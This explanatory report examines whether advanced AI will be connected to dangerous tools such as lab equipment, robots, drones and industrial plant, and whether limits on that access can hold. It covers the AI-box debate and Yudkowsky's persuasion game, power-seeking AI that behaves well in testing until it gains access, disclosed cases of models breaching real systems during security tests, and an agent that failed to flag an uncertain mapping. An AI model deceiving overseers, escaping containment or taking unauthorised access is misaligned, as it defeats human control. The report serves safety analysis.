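# Whether advanced AI will be given dangerous physical and technical tools, and whether limits on that access can hold

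## What it means for an AI to have access to a tool

Tool access is the ability of an artificial intelligence (AI) system to operate something outside itself, such as a search engine, an email account, a laboratory robot, or a pump at a waterworks. Most of the AI systems discussed here are large language models like Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's GPT, which take in text (and often images) and produce text. These models cannot send an email on their own, so developers have built programs that carry out the models' written instructions. Some of those programs now run physical equipment.

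People who study the risks of AI disagree about whether AI will be given dangerous tools and whether limits on that access can hold. Some expect companies and governments to connect powerful AI to dangerous equipment routinely, because AI is worth more to them when it is connected. Others answer that the equipment has owners, locks and often regulators, so the owners can grant narrow access and revoke it. Still others think official permission matters little, since an AI system may act through people or use access that nobody granted.

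In this report, a *tool* is anything outside an AI model that the model can operate, from a web search to a robot arm. An *agent* is an AI model placed in a program that lets it use tools, step by step, to pursue a goal. A *limit* is any barrier between a model and a tool's effect, such as a withheld password, a hardware stop or a law.

### How text comes to move a motor

The basic mechanism is the *tool call*, a structured request that the model writes and a surrounding program carries out. Anthropic's and OpenAI's developer guides, *How tool use works* and *Function calling*, describe nearly the same procedure.

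Along with the user's message, the program sends the model a description of each available tool: its name, what it does and what inputs it accepts. OpenAI's example is a weather tool that accepts a location. If the user asks about the weather in Paris, the model writes a request containing the tool's name and the value "Paris". The program then runs the code behind the tool, since, according to Anthropic's guide, "The model never runs anything on its own." The program sends the result (25 degrees, say) back to the model as more text. The model then either answers the user or writes another request, and the process repeats until the model makes no more requests or the program stops it.

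The model receives only a tool's description and results, never its code, so the process is the same whether the tool is a weather service or a motor. A request to turn a motor by five degrees is text, just like a request for a forecast, and the text alone does not reveal whether a real motor is attached. When Anthropic sampled nearly a million tool calls by customers' agents for *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), it could not tell whether the financial trades among them went through. Most tools run on the customer's computers, and the customer decides what to attach.

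A session at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory in California shows the steps between a typed request and the movement of a machine. *Lightfall* (Pandolfi, Guenzing and colleagues, 2026) describes control software for beamlines, the experimental stations around a particle accelerator that produces intense X-rays. On 19 May 2026 a scientist typed a request for an automatic scan that would move two parts of a detector, each over a range from 0 to 5. An agent running Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote a short series of tool calls that located a separate experiment-planning program, sent it the design and started the scan. Ordinary laboratory software then turned the scan into commands for the motor controllers, the motors moved, and the readings came back.

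The planning program, not the language model, chose the individual movements. It started with ten scattered positions and then used a statistical model to pick the next ones, so a handful of calls set off a long run of motion. Lightfall builds the agent's tool list from the same descriptions that its on-screen controls use, so no one wrote a special connection for each motor, and a newly installed function becomes available to the agent automatically.

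In *The Internet of Things Will Be the World's Biggest Robot* (2016), the security technologist Bruce Schneier described sensors as the eyes and ears of the internet, actuators (devices that move or switch something) as its hands and feet, and "the stuff in the middle" as its brain. In a later essay, he predicted that people would start connecting language models to both sensors and actuators in 2024.

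AI models can now act through tools, though so far mostly on computers. In late 2024 Anthropic introduced the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common format for connecting models to outside software. Stein (2026), in *How are AI agents used?*, gathered 177,436 public tools in this format. Tools that change something, rather than only read or analyse, rose from 27% of downloads in November 2024 to 65% in February 2026. Some of those tools steer drones, but software work accounts for 90% of downloads. Downloads record what developers install, so they are only a loose proxy for what agents do.

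### Where a limit can sit

Between the model's text and the motor there are several places to put a barrier:

- The model's training can make it decline a request, or stop and ask.
- The surrounding program can leave a tool off the list, check the values in a request, or hold it until a person approves.
- The credential, a login or digital token, can open some functions of a system and keep others shut.
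- The machine can have controllers and hardware stops that block a dangerous command from any sender.
- The organisation that owns the machine can decide who connects what to it, and can review changes.
- The law can forbid a connection, require a licence, or make somebody liable for the damage.

A limit set by training is only as reliable as the model's behavior. In *Strategies for Deploying AI Agents in Production at Scientific User Facilities*, Du, Yin and colleagues (2026) draw on their experience running agents at Argonne National Laboratory's X-ray source in Illinois. They treat the agent as a fallible operator and do not count written instructions to it as a safety boundary, because the model may misread or misapply them. They want travel ranges, speeds and exposure limits enforced in the equipment's own control layer wherever possible.

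Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* (2026) divides an agent into the model, the "harness" (the instructions and guardrails around it), the tools, and the environment in which it runs. The company calls each part a potential point of oversight and observes that most policy discussion concerns only the model. That criticism seems fair, but the division follows the parts of a software product, so it has no separate category for motor controllers or laws.

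### What makes a tool dangerous

Most tool calls are routine. In Anthropic's sample, only 0.8% of actions appeared irreversible, and 80% of calls came from agents with some visible safeguard, such as restricted permissions or human approval. One group of calls involved moving containers of metallic sodium and other reactive chemicals around laboratories, though Anthropic could not rule out that these were simulations. Claude classified the calls, which is another reason to treat the figures as rough.

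Anthropic's example of an irreversible action is sending an email to a customer, which will rarely hurt anyone. Irreversibility alone is therefore a poor measure of danger, and at least three other properties matter.

Scale is how many people, or how much property, one command can affect. Software agents increase scale because many run on the same few models. As Stein points out, a fault in one widely used model spreads to every agent built on it.

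The speed at which an AI acts through a tool determines whether a person has time to notice a problem and step in. Speed also makes mistakes harder to reverse. An operator can correct one wrong valve setting, but perhaps not the four hundred that followed while the operator was reading the first alarm.

The last property is how useful a tool is for making other tools. *Arguments for AI x-risk from catastrophic tools*, by the research group AI Impacts, applies this worry to "x-risk", meaning risk to humanity's existence. It argues that if some technologies could destroy humanity, and AI speeds their development and widens access to them, then AI adds to the danger even if it never has direct access to a weapon. AI Impacts also notes the obvious reply, that the same AI should speed up the defences, and that several versions of the argument don't settle how large the effect would be.

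People already use AI to build software tools for AI. Stein found signs of AI coding assistance in 6% of new MCP servers (the small programs that offer tools to agents) in January 2025 and in 62% in February 2026. The test was generous, since a single configuration file for a coding assistant was enough to count. These figures are little evidence that agents extend their own abilities without being asked.

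*TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (Liu, Saxena and Asthana, 2026) combines such measures by scoring agents from 1 to 3 on twelve dimensions, including reversibility and "blast radius", the scale of potential harm. Any single 3 puts the agent in the top risk tier, so low scores elsewhere cannot offset a grave danger. The principle is sound, but with twelve dimensions it puts many agents in the top tier. Long-term memory alone scores a 3, so a note-taking assistant that remembers last year's meetings is in the same tier as an agent running a furnace.

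The table below places five kinds of tool on the four measures. The entries are judgements about typical equipment, not measurements.

| Tool | Can people undo the effect? | Scale of one mishap | Speed | Use for making further tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratories | Usually; not if something harmful escapes | One room, or far more if the product spreads | Hours to weeks | High: new chemicals, materials and organisms |
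| Robots | Often; not an injury | The machine's surroundings, times the size of the fleet | Seconds | Moderate: robots can help to build and tend other machines |
| Drones | A survey flight leaves little to undo; a strike is final | One target each, more in a swarm | Seconds to minutes | Low |
| Industrial plant | A changed setting, yes; a wrecked turbine, only by replacing it | Up to a city or region | Seconds to hours | High for factories, low for waterworks |
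| Hacking software | Often not: stolen data stays stolen | Many networks at once | Seconds to days | High: it can open other tools on a network |

No row is worst in every column. An armed drone does permanent harm quickly but can't make anything. A laboratory works slowly, which gives people time to check what it is doing, but it can make things whose effects spread much further than a drone's. Hacking software is harder to rate because its danger depends on what else it can reach. If it is on a network connected to a power station, it carries some of the power station's dangers.

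### Four routes to a tool

At Berkeley, the laboratory runs the beamline, and its own staff wrote the software that gives the agent access. A grant from the tool's owner is the simplest route to access, and the one that licences and permission settings fit best.

A third party can also connect an AI to a tool. On 5 December 2024 an outside developer published an unofficial MCP server for Google Calendar. Anthropic added a ready-made calendar tool to its product four months later, and OpenAI did so after eight months. A calendar is fairly harmless, but an outsider could publish a connector for a more dangerous system in the same way. Outsiders write most of the connectors, though users lean towards the official ones. In Stein's collection, servers from registered companies accounted for fewer than 5% of the tools but 45 million of the 78 million downloads.

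An AI can also act through people who follow its advice. In December 2025, engineers at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory, which runs the Perseverance rover on Mars for NASA, used Claude to plan two of the rover's drives. The model studied images taken from orbit and data on the slope of the ground, then produced a path with waypoints, the fixed positions at which the rover takes up new instructions. The engineers ran the resulting commands through a virtual copy of the rover, checked more than 500,000 variables and sent the commands to Mars. Perseverance drove 210 metres on 8 December and 246 metres two days later. Anthropic's *Claude AI Powers NASA's First AI-Planned Mars Rover Drive* credits Claude with writing the commands, but the model had no direct connection to the rover, and people decided whether to send them. How much this arrangement limits an AI depends on how carefully people check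 its output. A technician who carries out an AI's suggestions without checking them gives it roughly the same access the technician has, and the AI's permission settings will not show that access.

Finally, an AI system can gain access without permission. Anthropic has disclosed four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real systems during cybersecurity tests. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reports that OpenAI has made a similar disclosure.

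### Two questions

The dispute is about whether people will give AI systems access to dangerous tools and, separately, whether they can limit that access effectively. The Berkeley beamline shows why a yes to the first question doesn't settle the second.

The laboratory connected a commercial language model to real motors so that scientists could run and adjust their instruments without waiting for a programmer. This case fits the prediction that access would come easily. The limits on that access do not depend on the model behaving well. Some functions are available to the agent only under a staff login, and a person must type yes before it makes large motor movements. Pandolfi and colleagues regard these checks as protection against slips. The primary safety mechanisms are the motor controllers and independent radiation protection systems, which block unsafe commands whether a model or a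 person sends them.

This evidence comes from one beamline, where Lightfall is still in testing, and Pandolfi and colleagues describe the safeguards without reporting any attempt to defeat them. The hardware limits at Berkeley protect equipment and people, but the agent and whoever is watching it still have to make sure the right motor moves. On 4 May 2026, while building a control panel at a scientist's request, the agent matched one of the named axes to the wrong device and did not flag the doubt. The scientist caught the error afterwards. A controller that checks travel limits will pass a command to the wrong motor as long as the movement is safe.

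## The case that access will be given by default

The Berkeley laboratory connected a language model to its motors because doing so saved its scientists time. Some writers expect people to give AI access to nearly every tool, including dangerous ones, for the same reason. *Access by default* is the claim that people will give AI dangerous tools unless someone makes an unusual effort to stop them.

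### The AI in a box

Around 2010, people who doubted that advanced AI was a threat often argued that nobody would be foolish enough to give such a machine much freedom. They expected its developers to keep it in a "box", a sealed computer that could affect the world only by talking to a few well-trained and suspicious gatekeepers. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, recall this debate and give two answers to the argument in *Can developers just keep the AI in a box?*, part of the online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

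Yudkowsky and Soares argue that AI companies won't keep their models shut in. The companies train models on computers connected to the internet and let them run code. They also build assistants that read users' email, because these make more money. Smaller firms connect each new model to every tool they can as soon as it is released. If one company did keep its AI shut in, Yudkowsky and Soares add, control of the future would pass to a more reckless developer.

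Their older answer is that isolation defeats the purpose of building the AI. Anyone can make an AI harmless by burying its computers in a dozen metres of concrete, but nobody can then use it to cure cancer. Once people act on its ideas, even ideas relayed by one trusted person, the AI can affect the world again and isolation no longer makes it safe. Yudkowsky once offered to pay someone $20 if he played the AI in a private chat and failed to persuade them to let it out of the box. He succeeded. One private game is weak evidence about AI, but it suggests that a gatekeeper who intends to keep an AI contained may still be persuaded to release it.

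Isolation makes an AI less useful to varying degrees, depending on how much of its output people can check. Claude's routes for the Perseverance rover were useful even though the model could not reach the rover, because engineers could test the commands in a simulation first. Some mathematical problems also have answers that are hard to find but easy to check. Yudkowsky and Soares have harder cases in mind. In their view, the reason to build a superintelligence, an AI far more able than any human, is to get inventions that no human could produce. They compare checking such an invention to checking a machine built by aliens who have a strong motive to deceive.

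### The argument in steps

A list of reckless companies does not show that careful ones will go along with them. Several writers have tried to explain why they would, and their arguments fit together like this:

1. An AI system is worth more to its owner when it can use tools.
2. Owners who withhold tools lose ground to owners who grant them.
3. Many separate companies, laboratories and governments make the decision, and none of them can decide for the rest.
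4. Each new grant looks small beside the access that AI already has.
5. Some of the harm falls on people who had no say and get none of the benefit.

Therefore, unless someone makes an unusual effort to prevent it, people will give AI dangerous tools.

The argument is not a proof, because its premises describe pressures, which people sometimes resist. The word "unusual" also needs a definition. Without one, if a government licensed every robotic laboratory and the licences worked, a defender of the argument could call that an unusual effort, and no evidence would count against the claim. The claim becomes testable if ordinary safeguards, such as product regulation, insurance and the threat of lawsuits, do not count as unusual. The history of other dangerous industries is then important evidence.

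### Why connected AI is worth more

The independent writer Gwern Branwen makes the economic case most clearly in a 2016 essay, *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*. The essay replies to Holden Karnofsky, who had proposed in the early 2010s that advanced AI should work like Google Maps, which recommends a route and leaves the driving to a person. Karnofsky called such a system "tool AI", meaning an AI that only gives answers, not a tool that an AI operates.

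Gwern objects that people want to reach their destination rather than just get good directions, and would rather have a machine that makes money than excellent advice about which stock to buy. An AI that only advises is also slowed down by needing a person to carry out each step.

Gwern uses Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering, to show how much a human check limits a system's speed. Speeding up one part of a process helps only in proportion to the time that part takes. If a human check takes up a fraction *h* of the total time, even infinitely fast machinery cannot make the process more than 1/*h* times faster. In Gwern's example, a person accounts for half the delay in a share-trading system, so speeding up the rest can at most double the system's speed, a limit that a rival system without the person doesn't face.

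Human approval also takes up a larger share of the total time as the AI improves. Suppose an agent takes 90 minutes to prepare a job and a person takes 10 minutes to approve it. Dropping the approval saves 10% of the time. If a better model prepares the same job in 9 minutes and approval still takes 10, the total falls to 19 minutes, and dropping the approval saves more than half of it.

People may also stop contributing much to the work they share with AI. In "advanced chess", a person and a program play as a team, and at first the person chose most of the moves. Gwern says that by about 2007, teams were increasingly losing because of human mistakes, some as trivial as clicking the wrong square. Gwern concedes that regulation and the fear of rare disasters or of many systems failing together may slow or stop the adoption of agents, but adds that "the pressure will always be there."

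The essay has a second argument, which is that acting makes an AI more intelligent. A robot arm that makes random movements will almost never grip an object, so a record of random movements contains almost no successes to learn from. An arm that can try its best guess, see what happens and try again will improve quickly. Gwern also offers what the essay calls a trivial proof: an agent can always choose to do nothing except answer questions, so the best agent must be at least as good as the best answer-only system. (This assumes that the agent has learned when to do nothing.)

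Both arguments support *dangerous* access less strongly than they seem to. Most of the actions in Gwern's examples take place inside a computer, such as choosing which data to learn from or how long to work on a problem. They give a reason to let an AI control its own calculations, but little reason to let it control physical equipment such as a furnace. Under Amdahl's law, only slow limits reduce overall speed. A stop in a motor controller takes no noticeable time, so a company gains no speed by removing it. If Gwern is right about the economics, companies would probably drop human approval well before they removed hardware stops.

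Other writers extend the argument to physical machines. *The AI industrial explosion, part 5*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that an AI able to do most office work could also learn to operate robots, and that robots with a capable operator would be valuable enough to give people "every incentive to push further". In *The Industrial Explosion*, by the research group Forethought, AI first directs human workers, and fully autonomous robot factories come later. Forethought also notes that many of the ways AI could overthrow humanity depend on it controlling new physical infrastructure. These forecasts concern systems much more capable than a beamline assistant, and they make a stronger case for the incentive than for the timing.

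In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith (2021) also thinks usefulness is the main reason to expect AI that plans and acts, because so much of what people want done, from running experiments to selling products, involves planning and acting. But he is more cautious than Gwern about how much follows from this. People have often been wrong to predict that a machine will need an ability because humans use it for the same task. A company could also split a job among several narrow systems and keep people in some of the roles, including oversight, although he expects pressure to automate those roles too as the machines get faster.

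### What decision-makers weigh

Carlsmith's report is about whether anyone would deploy an AI that later seeks power against its makers' wishes. Carlsmith uses "deployment" to mean the point at which a system moves from testing to real influence over the world, which can happen gradually through many small decisions. Attaching a new tool is one such decision, so the analysis applies fairly well to tool access.

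Whether decision-makers give an AI access to dangerous tools depends on what they believe about the system and what they stand to gain or lose. Their beliefs depend on how hard they have looked for problems, how good their tests are, how closely the tests resemble real use, and whether the AI has misled them. Profit, power, prestige and the excitement of discovery favour going ahead, as do the hope of solving a problem such as a disease and the fear that a competitor will get there first. The considerations against it are product failures, lawsuits, regulators, damaged reputations, concern for the public and the decision-makers' fear for their own safety.

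Nobody would knowingly deploy an AI that is obviously useless or out of control. Carlsmith points out that if developers can't stop cleaning robots from killing people's cats, the robots probably won't be profitable, and not many cats will die. The worry is about systems that do well in every test. Carlsmith imagines scientists who breed chimpanzees cleverer than humans and confine them in a laboratory, where they design vaccines and winning business strategies in exchange for food. The scientists know the chimpanzees would seize power if they could. Then a pandemic breaks out, or a rival country starts to use its own chimpanzees. Carlsmith doubts the confinement would last, because some people would accept the risk and those who refused would fall behind.

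A developer that spends less time on safety can move faster, which pushes a careful rival to cut corners. That gives the first developer a reason to cut more, and everyone must accept more risk or drop out. People have risked their lives for power, glory and scientific discovery, and Carlsmith doesn't find the usual objection, that no one would risk their own death for a market advantage, conclusive.

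Even without a race, an owner may give an AI dangerous access because outsiders would bear most of the harm. Suppose that connecting an AI to a plant saves its owner $1 million a year and creates an expected $5 million of damage, of which the owner would pay a tenth. The owner gains $500,000 by connecting it, while everyone together loses $4 million. Carlsmith compares this to carbon emissions, with the important difference that a developer might be among the first victims of an AI disaster, whereas an emitter suffers little from its own emissions. The developer may still go ahead if each decision adds little to the total risk.

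Small risks accumulate over many grants of access. If a hundred grants each carry an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of a serious accident, the chance of at least one accident is nearly 10%, though no one approved a risk of that size. People also tend to compare each grant with the previous one rather than with no access at all. Zvi Mowshowitz (2023) made this comparison in *GPT-4 Right Out of the Box* when OpenAI let its chatbot use outside services. Developers could already write programs connecting the model to almost anything, but Mowshowitz concluded that the change still added some risk, partly because easier connections would draw in people who couldn't write such programs, and partly because everyone might get into bad habits.

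### Fifty separate decisions

When many organisations could give an AI access to a dangerous tool, it can be likely that at least one will, even if each one is cautious. Suppose that 50 organisations could each grant access, and that each refuses with probability 95%. If they decide independently, the probability that all of them refuse is 0.95^50, or about 8%, which leaves about a 92% chance that at least one grants access.

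The table gives the chance that everyone refuses, for different numbers of organisations and different levels of caution.

| Organisations | Each refuses with 95% probability | Each refuses with 99% probability | Each refuses with 99.9% probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 60% | 90% | 99% |
| 50 | 8% | 61% | 95% |
| 200 | Below 0.01% | 13% | 82% |

The organisations that grant access need not be greedy or careless. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, modelled a group of people who all want what is best for everyone. Each member estimates the value of an action, with a random error, and goes ahead if the estimate is positive. If the action is harmful, the most optimistic member decides the outcome. When the true value is one standard deviation of the error below zero, a single member has a 16% chance of wrongly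 going ahead. With four members, the chance that at least one does so is about 50%.

Members who understand the unilateralist's curse can correct for it by demanding stronger evidence before they act, and Bostrom and colleagues calculate that this standard should rise quickly with the size of the group. *Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed*, a LessWrong post, similarly argues that people are mistaken to treat the curse as a flaw inherent to all agents. This is reassuring about well-meaning laboratories that know others face the same choice, but it offers little reassurance about a company seeking a larger market share, which has no reason to demand stronger evidence for everyone else's benefit.

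The most doubtful assumption in the calculation is that organisations decide independently, since they buy the same models, read about the same accidents and often hire the same lawyers. Correlated decisions make universal refusal more likely, but they also make the failures bigger. If all 50 organisations simply copied one another, the chance that all refuse would be 95%, the same as for one organisation. In a more realistic case, each organisation refuses with probability 99% in nine calm years out of ten, but with probability 59% in the tenth, when there is a war or a commercial panic. The average is still 95%, but the chance that everyone refuses in a given year is about 54% instead of 8%. In the bad year, about 20 of the 50 grant access at once.

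A regulator whose rule binds everyone changes the result most. If it refuses with probability 95% and everyone obeys, the chance of no access is 95%, whether there are 50 organisations or 5,000. The outcome then depends on one body's judgement and its ability to enforce the rule. Bostrom and colleagues also point out that national laws can recreate the problem among nations, because the most optimistic country will permit what the others forbid. If ten national regulators each refuse with probability 95%, the chance that all of them refuse is about 60%.

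Scientists have occasionally restrained their own research without a law requiring it. In 1974 a large group of American microbiologists agreed to pause research on recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms, until they could discuss its dangers. The pause held until a conference at Asilomar, California, in February 1975, where they broadly agreed on guidelines for resuming the work. They were one profession in one country and the pause lasted only months, so the case shows that voluntary restraint is possible, but not that it would last through a long commercial race.

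Another reason for caution about the 8% is that the calculation counts a single grant of access as a failure, which is right only for some tools. If one factory out of 50 connects an AI to its furnace, the danger is limited to that factory's workers and neighbours. But if one laboratory out of 50 lets an AI make a contagious organism, the caution of the other 49 may not prevent an outbreak. The many-actors argument is therefore strong for laboratories and hacking software, whose effects can spread, and much weaker for a single robot or furnace.

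### Medicines and aircraft

Competition does not always erode safety. Drug companies compete fiercely, with large rewards for being first to market, yet Carlsmith grants that the industry has not raced to the bottom on safety. Carlsmith suggests that market forces, regulation and legal liability may have set a high enough minimum standard. Liability, for instance, would reverse the decision in the plant example above, because an owner who had to pay for all $5 million of damage would leave the AI disconnected.

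Aviation has a similar history. Most passengers fly only because engineers can build airliners that rarely crash. Crashes are also expensive for the manufacturer. After two 737 MAX crashes, in 2018 and 2019, Boeing faced an estimated $20 billion in direct costs, according to a figure Carlsmith cites, and lost tens of billions more in cancelled orders.

These industries are evidence against access by default, because fairly ordinary safeguards worked in them. They also show that the second premise is too simple, because a company can fall behind by ignoring safety too.

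It is less clear how far the comparison with aircraft extends to AI. Aircraft became safe partly through crashes, which engineers could learn from because the damage from each one ended with the crash. Carlsmith thinks an AI that seeks power is more like an engineered virus that has escaped from a laboratory, which gets harder to contain the longer it spreads. Testing may also be less reliable for AI than for aircraft, because a sufficiently capable AI might behave well until it had the access it wanted.

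A drug regulator examines a fixed product before anyone can sell it, but the owner of one of today's AI agents can add a new tool at any time without applying for approval. A safety review of the original product may therefore describe a system that no longer exists.

The five premises therefore fit some tools much better than others. Email and web access are easy to grant and useful to almost everyone, and the harm from any one connection is small and widely spread. A waterworks gains less from letting an AI control its pumps, and its owner would face lawsuits and an angry city if something went wrong. The argument is persuasive for tools like email, but for systems like the waterworks it needs evidence that owners underestimate the danger or expect somebody else to bear the consequences.

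### Whether the safety community gave up too early

The argument so far is that access results from incentives, but some people in the AI safety community think their own choices also contributed. In a comment under Mowshowitz's post, one of them summarizes the history of the box debate roughly as follows. Yudkowsky warned that AI would kill everyone, and technological optimists suggested putting it in a box. Yudkowsky explained, persuasively, why a box would not hold. Years later the optimists agreed and stopped bothering with boxes, to the dismay of the people who had persuaded them.

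The commenter accepts that Yudkowsky was right about boxes, but says hardly anyone asked companies to use them anyway, and finds it odd to complain that the companies didn't. The commenter thinks OpenAI might have been slower to connect its models to the internet, perhaps by a year or two, if the safety community had pushed hard for isolation, but admits that no one can know.

Another participant says they had suggested a compromise the year before. Developers would train an AI on data with no information about humans or computers, test it in isolation, and sell harmless digital products it made, such as games. That would earn less than a connected AI but would give researchers something to study safely. Safety researchers replied that the plan would not contain a vastly superhuman system, so it would gain only a little time. A few months later, after seeing what companies were actually doing,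 some of them found it more reasonable. A third commenter blames the habit of rejecting every safeguard that isn't perfect, when an imperfect one might slow things down or give an earlier warning.

These recollections come from forum commenters with a view to defend, but they expose a gap between Yudkowsky and Soares's two answers. Even if a box would eventually fail to hold a superintelligence, that is no reason to leave weaker systems unboxed, and whether companies use boxes depends partly on how hard people press them to. Pressure might not have worked, however. One of the same commenters, who calls the neglect of isolation the community's largest failure, also expects that OpenAI and its competitors would have resisted, because they wanted the most capable systems they could get.

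## The case that access can be limited

Owners of dangerous things usually grant partial access to them, though the box debate treated access as all or nothing. A bank teller can pay out cash but can't open the vault alone, and a mechanic can repair an airliner's engine without being allowed to fly the plane. People who think limits on AI will hold expect owners to give it similarly narrow access, which they can widen or take back.

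Those who think access can be limited first point to how few organisations own a power station, a high-containment laboratory or a missile. These organisations answer to insurers, courts and often a licensing authority, and their staff already decide who may operate what. Having fewer owners also makes it likelier that all of them will refuse to give AI access. This applies to missiles but not to hacking software, which anyone can copy.

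Owners can also get much of an AI's value without giving it full control. An AI at a waterworks might read the sensors and suggest settings, or change the settings itself within a range fixed by engineers. If reading the sensors produces most of the savings, the owner has little reason to let the AI control the pumps.

### Planes that crash

People can decline to use a technology that is hard to make safe. Carlsmith argues that if engineers couldn't build planes that reliably stay up, people would stay on the ground instead of constantly dying in crashes. He reasons the same way about cleaning robots that kill cats.

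In *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor apply similar reasoning to AI as a whole. They expect AI to spread over decades, as electricity did, and most slowly where mistakes do the most harm. They had earlier listed about 50 uses of software that predicts people's behavior, such as crime or child neglect, and found that most still relied on decades-old statistical methods. They also describe Epic's hospital tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The tool looked accurate in internal tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. This example supports their view but also counts against it, because hospitals were already using the tool when its faults came to light.

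Unreliable products also tend to lose customers and licences. Narayanan and Kapoor observe that among self-driving car companies, Waymo expanded cautiously and took the lead, while Uber had to sell its self-driving unit and Cruise fell behind after losing its licence. This is a small sample, and Waymo also had the backing of Google's wealthy parent company.

Narayanan and Kapoor don't think markets are enough by themselves. Mines, meatpackers, garment factories and steamboat operators all competed by neglecting safety until regulators made them bear the cost. Social media companies have escaped similar pressure, partly because social harms are hard to trace to a particular product. Some dangerous AI tools raise the same problem. A company whose data turns up for sale may never learn whose agent stole it, whereas a robot that crushes a worker is easy to identify. Narayanan and Kapoor also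 leave military AI out of their analysis, so their forecast doesn't cover armed drones or missiles.

### The contractor and the bank account

A company can safely hire an untrustworthy worker who doesn't share its aims. Carlsmith imagines a contractor, Bob, who cares only about making money for himself. The company pays Bob for his work, never gives him access to its bank account, and relies on the law and social pressure to discourage theft.

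The example combines two kinds of control. Controlling a system's *options* means limiting what it could do if it tried, for instance by running it on a computer with no internet connection. Controlling its *incentives* means leaving an option open but making it a bad choice for the system. For example, an AI that could lie might choose not to because it expects people to catch it, or because it gets more of what it wants by cooperating.

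An owner can check an AI's options more easily than the effect of a penalty. Anyone can read a list of permissions, but to know whether a penalty will deter an AI, its owner must know what the AI is trying to achieve and how likely it thinks it is to get caught. It is also unclear what would deter an AI the way prison can deter a person. Most practical proposals for limiting access therefore deal with options.

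### Services, keycards and insiders

One proposal is to divide the work so that no single system needs many options. Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, argues that advanced AI could take the form of many separate services, each with a bounded task, instead of one general agent. In Drexler's example, a translation system might know a great deal of chemistry, history and psychology, and translate better for it, but it would still only take in text in one language and return it in another. Its developers could also test it thoroughly before release, because the finished service would be stable and wouldn't keep redesigning itself.

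Drexler accepts that competition may push people to let AI make fast, tactical decisions in markets and on battlefields. Strategic decisions have higher stakes, but speed matters less and people can evaluate an AI's advice before acting on it, so the incentive to give up control is weaker. This answers part of Gwern's argument about human delay, since a week of human review is a small delay in a decision that takes a year. It is less reassuring about weapons, because the decision to fire is usually tactical.

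AI companies have since built general models and connected them to many tools. After large language models arrived, Drexler restated the proposal in *Reframing Superintelligence + LLMs + 4 years*, which still treats general intelligence as something a flexible system of services can have. The Berkeley beamline partly fits that description, since its planning program is separate. But Carlsmith gives several reasons to expect general systems anyway: some tasks offer too little data to train a specialized system, specialized systems can be harder to coordinate, and a well-coordinated set of them may act like one general agent.

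A second proposal keeps the AI general-purpose but limits how people access it. *Structured Access* (Shevlane, 2022) compares this to a keycard that opens only certain rooms of a building. Users send requests to a model on its developer's computers and never receive a copy. The developer can then set rules about who uses the model and for what, watch for violations, and withdraw a capability that turns out to be harmful. The developer must also stop users from copying or altering the model, because someone with their own copy can retrain it to remove the safeguards.

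Releasing only part of a model is a poor way to limit its use. Researchers at Microsoft worried that their chatbot DialoGPT would produce offensive text, so they published it without the final piece of code needed to generate text. Users could not use the model until they replaced that code, and then they had full use of it. Shevlane concludes that no level of partial disclosure gives people enough knowledge for the good uses but too little for the bad ones.

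Shevlane is mainly concerned with people misusing a model, but the owner of a tool can protect it from an AI in the same way. Laboratories that make DNA to order, for example, keep the machines and are expected to screen each order for dangerous sequences. An AI agent's order would face the same screening as a person's. As more laboratories buy their own machines, some biologists want manufacturers to build in locks.

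Structured access works less well for a car, which must carry its AI on board because it can't rely on an internet connection. Structured access also can't recall an open-weight model (one that anyone can download and run), and it gives a model's owner a lot of power. Shevlane replies that governments or independent bodies could set the rules, and that giving everyone a copy lets people use the technology as they like but gives them no say over how others use it. Still, an owner who sets the rules can later relax them. In 2021 OpenAI was steering outside developers away from building open-ended chatbots on GPT-3, but in November 2022 it released its own, ChatGPT.

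Narayanan and Kapoor think debates about control focus too much on the extremes of training a model to behave well and having a person approve every action. They are nearly as doubtful about human approval as Gwern is. In most settings, they say, either the person approves actions without really checking them or the company loses business to a less careful rival. They prefer older engineering methods between the two extremes. One is *least privilege*, the security rule that a program receives only the permissions its task needs. Another is the circuit breaker, which halts a system when some measurement passes a threshold. Regulators added circuit breakers to share trading after the "flash crash" of 2010, in which automated trading probably played a part.

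Satya Nadella, the chief executive of Microsoft, gave companies similar advice in October 2026 in *Models as Insider Risks in the Super Intelligence Era*. Nadella recommends treating an AI model like a powerful employee, who could make a mistake or come under someone else's control without being malicious. Companies already know how to manage such employees by limiting their privileges and logging what they do. The controls must be outside the model, since a company that relies on one model to watch another may end up with what Nadella calls "nested black boxes". Constantin (2026) reports in *Nadella wants an emergency brake for AI models that may be compromised* that Nadella's seven rules also include a way to stop a model in an emergency.

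Microsoft sells security software, so the advice suits its business. It is still notable that a leading seller of AI tells customers they remain responsible despite a model maker's assurances. But Nadella also writes that companies are already giving these systems access to their most sensitive data and letting them take "mission-critical actions". That supports the case for access by default as much as the case for limits.

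### Coded locks on nuclear weapons

Governments were limiting access to dangerous things long before AI existed, and two of their methods resemble these proposals. The first is the permissive action link, a lock inside a nuclear weapon that prevents anyone from arming it without the right code.

The United States introduced these locks for weapons it kept in Europe. In 1960 members of Congress toured bases where allied aircraft stood ready with American bombs attached, and found that sometimes a single American sentry was all that prevented a foreign pilot from using one. In June 1962 President Kennedy ordered locks for the weapons assigned to NATO. With a lock in place, neither the ally that had the aircraft nor the American troops guarding the bomb could use it until the code came down the American chain of command. Later versions locked out anyone who entered too many wrong codes.

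The locks took decades to spread, largely because commanders feared that a lock might stop them from firing in a war. American missile submarines had no comparable coded lock until the 1990s. According to a BBC investigation, Britain's air force secured its nuclear bombs with a key like a bicycle lock's until it retired them in 1998. Bruce Blair, a former American launch officer, wrote in 2004 that the US Air Force had kept the launch code for its Minuteman missiles at eight zeros until 1977 so that the lock would never delay a launch. The US Air Force has denied this.

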